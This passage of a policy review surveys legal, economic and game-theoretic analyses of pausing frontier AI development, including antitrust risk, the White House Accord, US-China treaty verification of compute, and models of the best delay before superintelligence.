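The third step causes most of the legal trouble because, from the outside, it can look like a cartel restricting supply. Suppose one company's model fails a hacking test and two competitors stop similar work. Customers then have to wait for all three models, even though the competitors' models may have passed every test.

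*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how American courts might treat an agreement between AI companies to pause development. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A formal pact therefore carries the most legal risk, while a company that pauses by itself is fairly safe because there is no agreement. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when to trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend but can still work like a pact.

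A safety defense might not succeed even if a court agreed to weigh benefits and harms. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Felstead acknowledges that courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

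Firm commitments, notices to competitors, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause work, but they also increase the antitrust risk because they help to prove that an agreement exists. Guidance from federal antitrust agencies would reduce the legal uncertainty. A statute that required companies to stop at a set capability would largely remove the problem, since companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Companies that want a joint pause therefore have a good reason to ask for legislation, though Felstead considers it the least likely solution in the near term.

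### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the companies' main joint promise so far. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. The Accord does not require a pause, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

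An auditor could still find problems that a company had missed or ignored, and a bad report would embarrass the company in front of investors. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outside evaluators can currently only inspect and warn, and that only the companies can stop. They also argue that authority to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. OpenAI and Anthropic have now used theirs, but the Accord gives no outsider similar authority.

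Earlier promises to the White House, made under President Biden, had mixed results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about those promises. The average was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent. Companies may have kept some promises without saying so, especially about security, so these scores could be too low. The Accord's auditors could correct that if the companies give them enough access and let them publish their findings.

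### Who gains from pacing

Some critics think AI companies call for slower development to help themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Its share sale in November raised a record $81 billion.

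*Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece on the conservative site Hot Air, claims that the outside auditors Amodei wants would come from a network of organizations tied to Anthropic by money and personal relationships. The piece treats these ties as proof that Anthropic would control the auditors. That does not follow, but an evaluator that depends on a company's money or goodwill may hesitate to criticize it. A law could reduce the problem by having a public agency choose the auditors and pay them from a fee on all developers.

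A uniform slowdown would also suit the leading company better than pausing alone. A company three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead if it paused by itself for six weeks, but would keep all of it if the law made every company pause. This supports the critics' suspicion, but a company that sincerely feared the technology would also prefer a uniform slowdown.

Amodei says he wants safety work to catch up with capabilities. He opposes a full pause partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his September essay, he acknowledged that people had long accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit. The company's delay of its next model is some evidence of sincerity, since no law required the delay and competitors did not have to match it.

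Other critics think the companies ask for too little. Amodei's proposed law might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI instead, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Zvi objects to Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models while setting an example of caution. He thinks this encourages rivals to copy its safety practices but also to race toward superintelligence. He also considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate.

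The details of a proposed rule are better evidence of whether it would work than the motives behind it, because a self-interested company can propose a good rule. The waiting period, for example, would most burden companies that rely heavily on their newest models for research, including Anthropic.

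## Stopping alone, and whether an agreement could hold

A law that slowed every American AI company equally would protect each of them from losing ground to the others, but not to companies in China. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a leading country could stop before a rival caught up, and how long two countries could keep an agreement to stop together.

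### How long a leader could stop alone

In Gan's model, the trailing country (the follower) advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. This learning closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows.

A simplified version with constant research speeds shows the effect. Suppose the leader is 6 units ahead and advances 1 unit a month. The follower also advances 1 unit a month, with 0.2 coming from its own research and 0.8 from learning from the leader, equal to about 13 percent of the gap each month. Then the leader stops. After six months the gap has shrunk to 1.9 units, but the follower has slowed to 0.45 units a month because it has less left to learn. It takes about 12 months in total to catch up, while a follower that made all its progress through its own research would take only six.

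Gan's full model adds growing compute and AI that speeds up research. In it, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader, and takes 12 months to catch up if the leader stops. Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments, then calculated the 81 percent that would make them consistent. The six-month lag is close to recent estimates for open models, but nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from the leader.

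A leader could also slow down without stopping. In the example, it stays ahead if it uses about 0.86 percent of its compute to make models more capable. If it uses only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

The leader could instead try to slow the follower. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, for example through better security, raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, raises it to 13.3 months. Gan does not model what either measure would cost.

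### How a domestic rule can raise the total risk

A catastrophe such as loss of control could begin in either country. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which an unregulated leader takes 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, and its project has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the follower also races, and learns about safety half as fast, the total chance of catastrophe rises to 80 percent.

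Gan then tests versions of the AI Futures Project's options for an American law, applying them only to the leader. The results depend heavily on whether the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes, for example because it uses its AI to stop the other's project.

| Policy in the leading country | Total risk if the danger ends when one country finishes | Total risk if both projects run to the end |
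|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Only older models may help with research | 87% | 97% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute going to customers | 71% | 96% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capabilities and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |

The monthly ceiling lowers the risk posed by the leader's own project from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent. It slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up, so the world spends longer with two very capable projects, one of them much less careful. The rule on older models has a similar effect. Fixed compute shares spread the delay over the whole period and avoid much of this problem.

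This perverse effect disappears if both projects run to the end, because the ceiling then leaves the total at 99 percent and the rule on older models lowers it slightly. But most domestic rules do little good in that case, because the follower's project remains dangerous whatever the leader does.

### Why an agreement weakens with time

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same while their safety research continues. A 24-month joint pause cuts the total risk to 7 percent if the danger ends when one country finishes, but only to 79 percent if the danger continues after that.

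Each country would still be tempted to cheat. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly resumes development and isn't caught, it receives 3.2, while the country that keeps waiting receives 0.6. Unlike in Carlsmith's stag hunt, a country does better by cheating even if it trusts the other completely, so the agreement needs monitoring. If a country discovers cheating in time, it restarts its own program and both race again.

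A country considering cheating therefore compares a certain payoff of 2.5 with a gamble that yields 3.2 if it isn't discovered in time and 1.0 if it is. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. At the start of the pause, "in time" means within the 12 months the follower needs to catch up. Monitoring good enough for that reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, which is less than the 1.5 each gains by pausing instead of racing.

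However, compute keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the example. A secret project that starts later has more chips, so it catches up faster. Catching up takes 8.6 months for a project that starts one year into the pause and 5.7 months for one that starts two years in. Monitors then have to work faster, and the cost rises to 1.20 at one year and 1.80 at two. It passes 1.5 at month 18.9, after which at least one country would rather race than accept the cost.

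| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| A country needs two months to restart after discovering cheating | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

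Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring. The model stops applying at 31.8 months because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and a country that started cheating later would not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Gan compares these results with the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China sign an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. That pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in the basic example. In the model, a treaty that also froze each country's stock of chips would remove the cause of the decline.

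Deterring a rational government is also easier than stopping a determined one. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 percent chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

Gan assumed these inputs rather than estimating them. No evidence supports the values placed on survival or control, and small changes in the assumptions shift the dates a lot. The basic example puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if both countries pause and 40 percent if both race. When Gan uses the scenario's much higher racing risk, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the other country keep cheating than restart, so its threat to restart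 is not credible. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, cooperation ends almost immediately because it is worth less.

Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In the example, a follower that secretly overtakes a leader still loses the race to the final milestone once the leader restarts. Cheating would help the follower only if it could use its lead in the meantime, perhaps for military advantage.

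The month figures are therefore of little use for planning a treaty. The direction of the effects is more believable, since each side gets less warning as the stock of chips grows and more as detection becomes cheaper or faster.

### What monitors could check

A 32 percent chance of discovery is useful only if monitors can achieve it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that monitors have to confirm both that known data centers are doing what their owners declare and that nobody has large undeclared ones. Their working paper, which draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

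**Chip counts.** Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique number in a registry, recording every transfer and auditing owners at random. This would be easier for new chips than for those already sold, especially smuggled ones. Even a good count may show only that chips are missing, as Nvidia's check of Megaspeed did.

To check a chip's location, a server at a known site sends it a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. An owner can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the key. A chip disconnected from the network cannot answer, and monitors would then have to find out whether it was broken, in storage or being used to train a secret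 model.

Location checks are close to being widely used, now that Nvidia plans to require its tracking software at some foreign cloud companies. But a method that works for an American export rule may not work for a treaty. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which the company denied. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems facing any method built into chips.

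**Data center inspections.** Inspectors can compare the number of chips in a building with the registry, and satellite images can help them find undeclared sites. This requires little new technology, but inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them. Barnett adds that governments may refuse to open military data centers. He suggests that if no other monitoring method could be trusted, countries could disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be convincing, but the owners would lose all the income from running existing models.

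**Proving what a chip computed** is the least developed method. One version relies on records of the model's state that the developer saves during training. Inspectors choose some stretches of training at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. Suppose a developer divides a run into 10,000 stretches and falsifies 1 percent of them. Repeating 300 random stretches would catch at least one false record about 95 percent of the time, using 3 percent of the original computing. But differences in how chips round numbers can make honest repeats differ slightly, and a dishonest developer could design code or data to fool the test.

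Repeating declared work would not reveal undeclared work on the same chips. To detect it, monitors could compare a data center's measured power use with what the declared work should need. If the estimate were off by 5 percent in a center with 100,000 chips, 5,000 chips could do other work unnoticed. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations a year, 60 times the example treaty ceiling of 10²⁴.

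Monitors could also attach devices that read the data passing between chips, or have the chips keep their own secure logs. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could probably get around all the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Many of the necessary devices do not exist yet, or no one has seriously tried to defeat them.

**Interviews and whistleblowers** need the least preparation. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and regularly asking them about their work. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and interviews would reveal much less once AI did most of the research.

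How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each of 200 participants in a hypothetical project independently has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing it in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 63 percent. With 20 participants, it is under 10 percent. Real participants may be far less likely to talk, as they were for many years in the Soviet biological weapons program.

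Four independent methods that each had a 10 percent chance of catching a cheat in time would together have a 34 percent chance, just enough for the start of Gan's pause. But a government that planned to cheat would prepare for all four, so the methods would probably not fail independently. Gan also assumes that every discovery is correct and public, whereas real monitors would produce false alarms and evidence that the accused government could dispute.

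### Where Koonin is right

Koonin thinks AI inspectors would have nothing to inspect, because a data center that trains language models differs only in degree from one that does other work.

Belfield answers that the degree matters. Frontier training takes huge, visible and expensive infrastructure, which he expected only five to ten of the largest companies to have. A developer who rents chips is still visible to the company that owns them, and Belfield proposes requiring cloud companies to report large computing jobs.

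Koonin also compares what inspectors can learn inside a nuclear plant with what someone can learn about AI from outside a data center. But nuclear inspectors need to go inside too, because the same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and a building full of them may look much the same from the road in either case.

On the evidence so far, governments can find the places where frontier training happens, as Belfield argues, but they can't yet reliably tell what a particular cluster is computing, as Koonin argues. Koonin is also right that they have little to look for once a model exists as a file or can be trained on a few hundred chips. An agreement to limit the largest clusters is therefore much closer to being verifiable than one that allows them but forbids certain kinds of training. As better methods reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous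 model, governments will find such training harder to detect.

### What American and Soviet inspectors managed

The United States and the Soviet Union took decades to let each other inspect their nuclear weapons. In 1963, they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, partly because they could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In 1972, they agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles, which they verified mainly by satellite, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

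Inspectors gained much more access under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors from the other side watched. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah.

The Votkinsk factory made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors used an X-ray scanner to tell which kind was leaving the factory. Under later treaties, inspectors counted the warheads on missiles while the hosts kept the warheads covered to hide their design. Inspectors monitoring AI development would similarly need to learn whether a training run was legal without learning how to copy the model.

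The comparison is less encouraging on speed. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment that distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and having time to respond. With thousands of warheads on each side, a few dozen hidden ones would have changed little, so inspectors could work slowly. A hidden AI project could matter within months, and copying a finished model is much easier than building another missile.

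Inspections also have to last. Those under the 1987 treaty ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are still far from agreeing to inspections. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, but kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). At the White House later that week, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a communication channel. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

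The White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first need a system requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other. The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty could give Washington the company reports it needs if Congress passes the bill.

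On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could later help negotiators define what a treaty should limit, though agreeing on a test does not oblige anyone to stop if a model fails it.

Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on November 19 and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

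Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The military promise goes further than one from 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it covers only how armed forces use AI and would not slow the development of new models. It would also be very hard to check, because software that recommends a strike to an officer can look almost the same as software that orders one.

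None of these published commitments limits training or lets either country inspect the other's data centers. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who criticized the Megaspeed listing, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He argued that China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

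## What delay would buy

A law or an agreement between states that delayed AI development by several years would make AI safer only if people used the time to learn how to control it or prepare for it. Otherwise, the same model would be as dangerous in 2032 as in 2028. During the delay, people would die of diseases that better AI might have cured, other disasters would remain possible, and existing models would stay in use.

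### Waiting from the standpoint of people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs the risks of launching superintelligence against the benefits for people alive today. It compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He also assumes that if it goes well, medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

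Governments could also delay AI while safety research makes it less dangerous. In Bostrom's timing model, ordinary deaths continue during the delay, and the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is shorter when safety research is very fast, because the danger soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is longer if people care less about the distant future, because the extra centuries of life that AI could bring then count for less. For many of the model's parameter settings, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to very capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

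Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. In the forum version, he says he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk but set it aside. People who give future generations much weight have more reason to wait, because extinction would prevent all later lives, while a few years' delay would do those generations little harm.

Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high. That rate is 2.5 percent a year, which follows from an average of 40 remaining years if the risk of dying is constant. Carlsmith uses 0.75 percent, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives nearly the same rate. People now alive will die at higher rates as they age, so 2.5 percent makes more sense for a delay of decades than for one of a few years.

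Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1 percent a year, or roughly 10 percent a century.

### How long waiting pays

An example shows how much the choice of rate matters. Suppose that the risk of losing control of superintelligence starts at 20 percent and halves with every five years of safety research, and that safe superintelligence would eliminate the background risk. After t years, the risk from AI is 0.2 × 2^(−t/5) and falls at a rate of 0.0277 × 2^(−t/5) per year.

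Delay is worthwhile as long as the risk from AI falls faster than background risk accumulates. These rates become equal after 9.4 years if background risk is measured by Carlsmith's rate for individual death (0.75 percent), and after 24.0 years if it is measured by his rate for other existential catastrophes (0.1 percent).

This is an approximation because it counts all the background risk as a loss caused by waiting. Someone who dies during the delay loses no extra centuries of life if superintelligence would have killed them anyway. Multiplying the background rate by the chance that AI goes well corrects for this and gives 9.8 and 24.0 years.

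Launching superintelligence at once gives an 80 percent chance of surviving to benefit from it. Waiting 9.4 years raises an individual's chance to 88 percent, and waiting 24 years raises civilization's to 97 percent. For an individual, even a longer delay than is ideal is better than launching at once, up to about 29 years.

The table uses the corrected calculation.

| Risk from AI | Best delay at 0.75% a year | Best delay at 0.1% a year |
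|---|---|---|
| Starts at 20%, halves every 2 years | 6.5 years | 12 years |
| Starts at 20%, halves every 5 years | 9.8 years | 24 years |
| Starts at 20%, halves every 20 years | 3.4 years | 57 years |
| Starts at 5%, halves every 5 years | None | 14 years |
| Stays at 20% because research yields nothing | None | None |

If research yields nothing, an individual's chance of benefiting falls from 80 to 74 percent with a ten-year delay, and civilization's falls from 80 to about 79 percent.

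These results also suggest when to stop waiting. If the risk from AI halves every five years, the best time to proceed is when it has fallen to about 5 percent at the individual rate, or 0.7 percent at the civilizational rate. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was likewise surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Carlsmith criticizes advocates of restraint who would wait for a formal proof of safety or a near-universal consensus, however much harm the delay does. In the example, reducing the risk to 1 percent takes about 22 years, more than twice the best delay for an individual.

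The background risk may not stay constant. Carlsmith thinks that AI could make engineered pandemics more likely during a pause, though existing AI tools could help prevent them. If the yearly risk to civilization rose from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, the best delay in the example would fall from 24 to about 13 years. He also doubts that superintelligence would remove every other danger at once. If it didn't, waiting for it would mean giving up less protection.

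### When extra months add danger

Companies develop AI through a series of models that can each do harm while in use, whereas the example treats superintelligence as a single launch. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates two kinds of danger. "State hazard" is the danger of having a model of a given ability, and it accumulates every month. "Step hazard" is the danger of training a stronger model, and it depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take.

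Slowing down spreads the same steps to superintelligence over more months. Suppose existing models carry a hazard of 1 percent a month and the steps carry 10 percent in total. If researchers learn nothing about safety, the hazards add up to 20 percent over ten months and 30 percent over twenty.

Safety research can reverse this result. For a short pause, Gan measures the value of an extra month as

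value = m × A − w

Here A is the total danger still ahead, m is roughly the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and w is the monthly danger from the model already in use. Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's scenario of 18 months of unregulated development with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the start, the model in use is weak and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so an extra month of pause is valuable. Its value turns negative at month 15.9, when the model in use is already dangerous and little danger remains ahead for research to prevent. If all computing went to customers during the pause, it would turn negative a month earlier.

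In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start that moves the computing used for capability research to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The result depends heavily on m, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a value that fits the AI Futures Project's judgment that regulation could lower the risk to 40 percent. That value implies that a company's usual safety research halves later danger about every eight months, compared with every five years in the earlier example.

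If safety research achieved nothing, two of the AI Futures Project's proposals would raise the chance of catastrophe in this scenario. Fixed compute shares would raise it by 5.4 percentage points. Letting only older models help with research would raise it by 16.8 points, because that rule adds most of its delay near the end, when models are most dangerous.

Legislators therefore have to choose between a predictable delay and a limit on the danger. A law that fixes compute shares makes the delay predictable, but the remaining danger depends on how well safety research goes. A monthly ceiling on risk limits the danger, but the delay lengthens if research goes badly. In Gan's scenario, staying under the ceiling requires a delay of 12 months if research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

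A government that fears a foreign rival might want to promise both to keep risk below a set level and to delay development by no more than 12 months. It cannot keep both promises under any rule if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. Gan has a plan that would keep both if the figure is at least 69 percent. The company spends a year using all its computing power for safety, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can match its original pace of research with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

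### Whether safety research needs stronger models

One objection to an early pause is that researchers cannot study systems that do not exist yet. Partly for this reason, Bostrom advises moving quickly and pausing late. Amodei likewise thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. But anything researchers learn early can protect every later model.

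Gan compares pauses that start at different times. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, starting immediately is still best. Starting later helps only if early knowledge also loses much of its value. If half of that knowledge is useless by the end, the best time to start is month 9.2. A pause starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate start and 75 percent for no pause. In this scenario, pausing at all matters much more than choosing the best month, provided the pause does not come too late.

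How long a pause has to last depends on who does the safety research. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of it because human researchers are few and slow. He thinks a few years could make a large difference, but researchers would need computing power and access to fairly capable models during the pause. That makes the pause harder to enforce, since people could use the same chips and models to improve capabilities.

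Yudkowsky and Soares would use a delay to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the biology, create the enhanced people and wait for them to do the research. Running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer would avoid some of these delays, but he thinks the technology is still far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. He also doubts that governments could restrain AI for decades. A plan that relies on human enhancement therefore needs a much stronger agreement than one that relies on AI-assisted research.

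### Chips and methods that pile up

Another objection is that a pause would store up progress instead of preventing it. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better methods, so companies could make a sudden leap when the pause ended. Critics call this stored-up potential an overhang. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project warn about it.

The leap in capabilities after a pause could be large. If companies' computing power doubled every six months during a two-year pause, they would have 16 times as much at the end. If better methods also cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, each chip would achieve nine times as much, and the combined effect would equal a 144-fold increase in computing power. Companies might then skip the intermediate models that would have revealed problems while the stakes were lower, and society would have less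 time to adapt.

A pause can lower the risk even if development restarts faster afterwards. Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month period, during which computing keeps growing but nobody learns anything about safety. This pause still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the weak first model does little harm during the wait and companies then spend less time with each of the more dangerous models. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8.

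But Gan assumes that each step is equally dangerous however quickly companies take it. If companies test less when they hurry, a faster restart could cancel the pause's benefit or make the pause harmful.

Governments could also lift the restrictions gradually, as in Carlsmith's proposal for approval at each new level of capability. A 144-fold increase is about seven doublings, so if the law allowed one doubling every two months, companies would take about 14 months to reach the full increase. Limits on chip production would make the overhang smaller, and methods would probably improve more slowly if researchers could not run large experiments.

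None of this would help if a treaty collapsed or a new government suddenly repealed the law, so the objection is strongest against a long pause that nobody can reliably end in an orderly way.

### Learning about harm by waiting or by using

Delay may also be useful when nobody knows whether a technology is harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can adopt a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but it may have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back to the old technology, and the damage is proportional to how capable the new one has become.

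Society becomes more confident as time passes without a disaster. If p is the initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and disasters from a dangerous technology arrive at a rate of λ a year, the probability after t quiet years is

p(t) = p e^(−λt) ÷ (p e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 50 percent and λ is 0.1, so that if a technology is dangerous, the danger takes ten years on average to appear. The probability that the technology is dangerous falls to 27 percent after ten years with no sign of danger, and to 12 percent after twenty.

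Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology slowly at first, starting where it could do least harm, and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. If the possible damage is large, society should adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, at least after an initial period. This is because its potential for damage also grows faster, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large benefits still to come. Private companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes tailored to each sector could correct this, or governments could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

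This supports gradual adoption more than slower development. A hospital could wait to adopt an AI system while companies continued to train better ones. The conclusion also depends on people learning about the danger at the same rate whether or not they use the technology.

Another economist, Joshua Gans, finds in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if people discover harms mainly through use, faster adoption is generally better because problems come to light sooner. A summary of his work, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, adds that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it or are very worried about them. Learning through use suits harms that people can notice and repair, such as bias in hiring software, but it is a poor way to discover whether a system will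 escape human control.

### What people would give up

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth. In his model, AI raises growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year, and society chooses how long to keep using it. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people grow richer.

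Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Using AI for another year then gains them 10 percent of a year's consumption, while the added risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent (1 percent times six), so they should continue. As they grow richer, the relative value of a year of life rises, and they should stop once it reaches ten times what they consume in it.

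In Jones's model, if doubling people's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, they stop AI after 40 years and accept a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If doubling it cuts that value to a quarter, they stop after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4 percent. People therefore give up much less by delaying AI if its main benefit is to make rich people richer. But Bostrom notes that if AI also saves lives, people in the model should accept a much higher risk. Extra years of life do not lose their value as quickly as extra goods.

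Delay would also affect people who already use AI. Suppose a regulator wanted Gan's plan, which begins with a year of safety research, to work even if research were only 69 percent as productive as assumed. Customers would receive no service during the 30 months of development, however productive the research proved to be, and would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, the version of the plan least harmful to customers would reduce that value by 4.1 percent over five years, but still by about half over the first two.

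A regulator could instead divert computing from customers to safety research, without slowing capability research. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) estimates that this could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, with customers losing 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the 18-month period. If the initial risk were 25 percent, it would fall to 14 percent. Taking the computing from capability research would delay the most advanced model, but customers would lose less that way unless the finished model would improve their services by more than about 34 percent.

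### Why competing companies go faster

Even if a delay would benefit everyone, competing companies have reasons not to choose it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies in a race. Each gains commercially by finishing first, but a catastrophe caused by any of them would hurt all three. A company deciding whether to speed up therefore weighs its whole commercial gain against only part of the added danger.

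The racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule made every company devote the same share of its computing to capability research, and set that share in their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1 percent. Commercial rivalry accounts for most of the difference when the initial risk is 75 percent, but for an average of 44 percent of it when the initial risk is 25 percent. At that lower risk, the companies' disregard for the danger to others accounts for more than rivalry does.

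A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. Rules that require safety work also leave most of the problem in place. If every company had to use 25 percent of its computing for safety but could still race, the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. Gan expects the White House Accord to leave the pace unchanged because it requires audits but doesn't limit speed.

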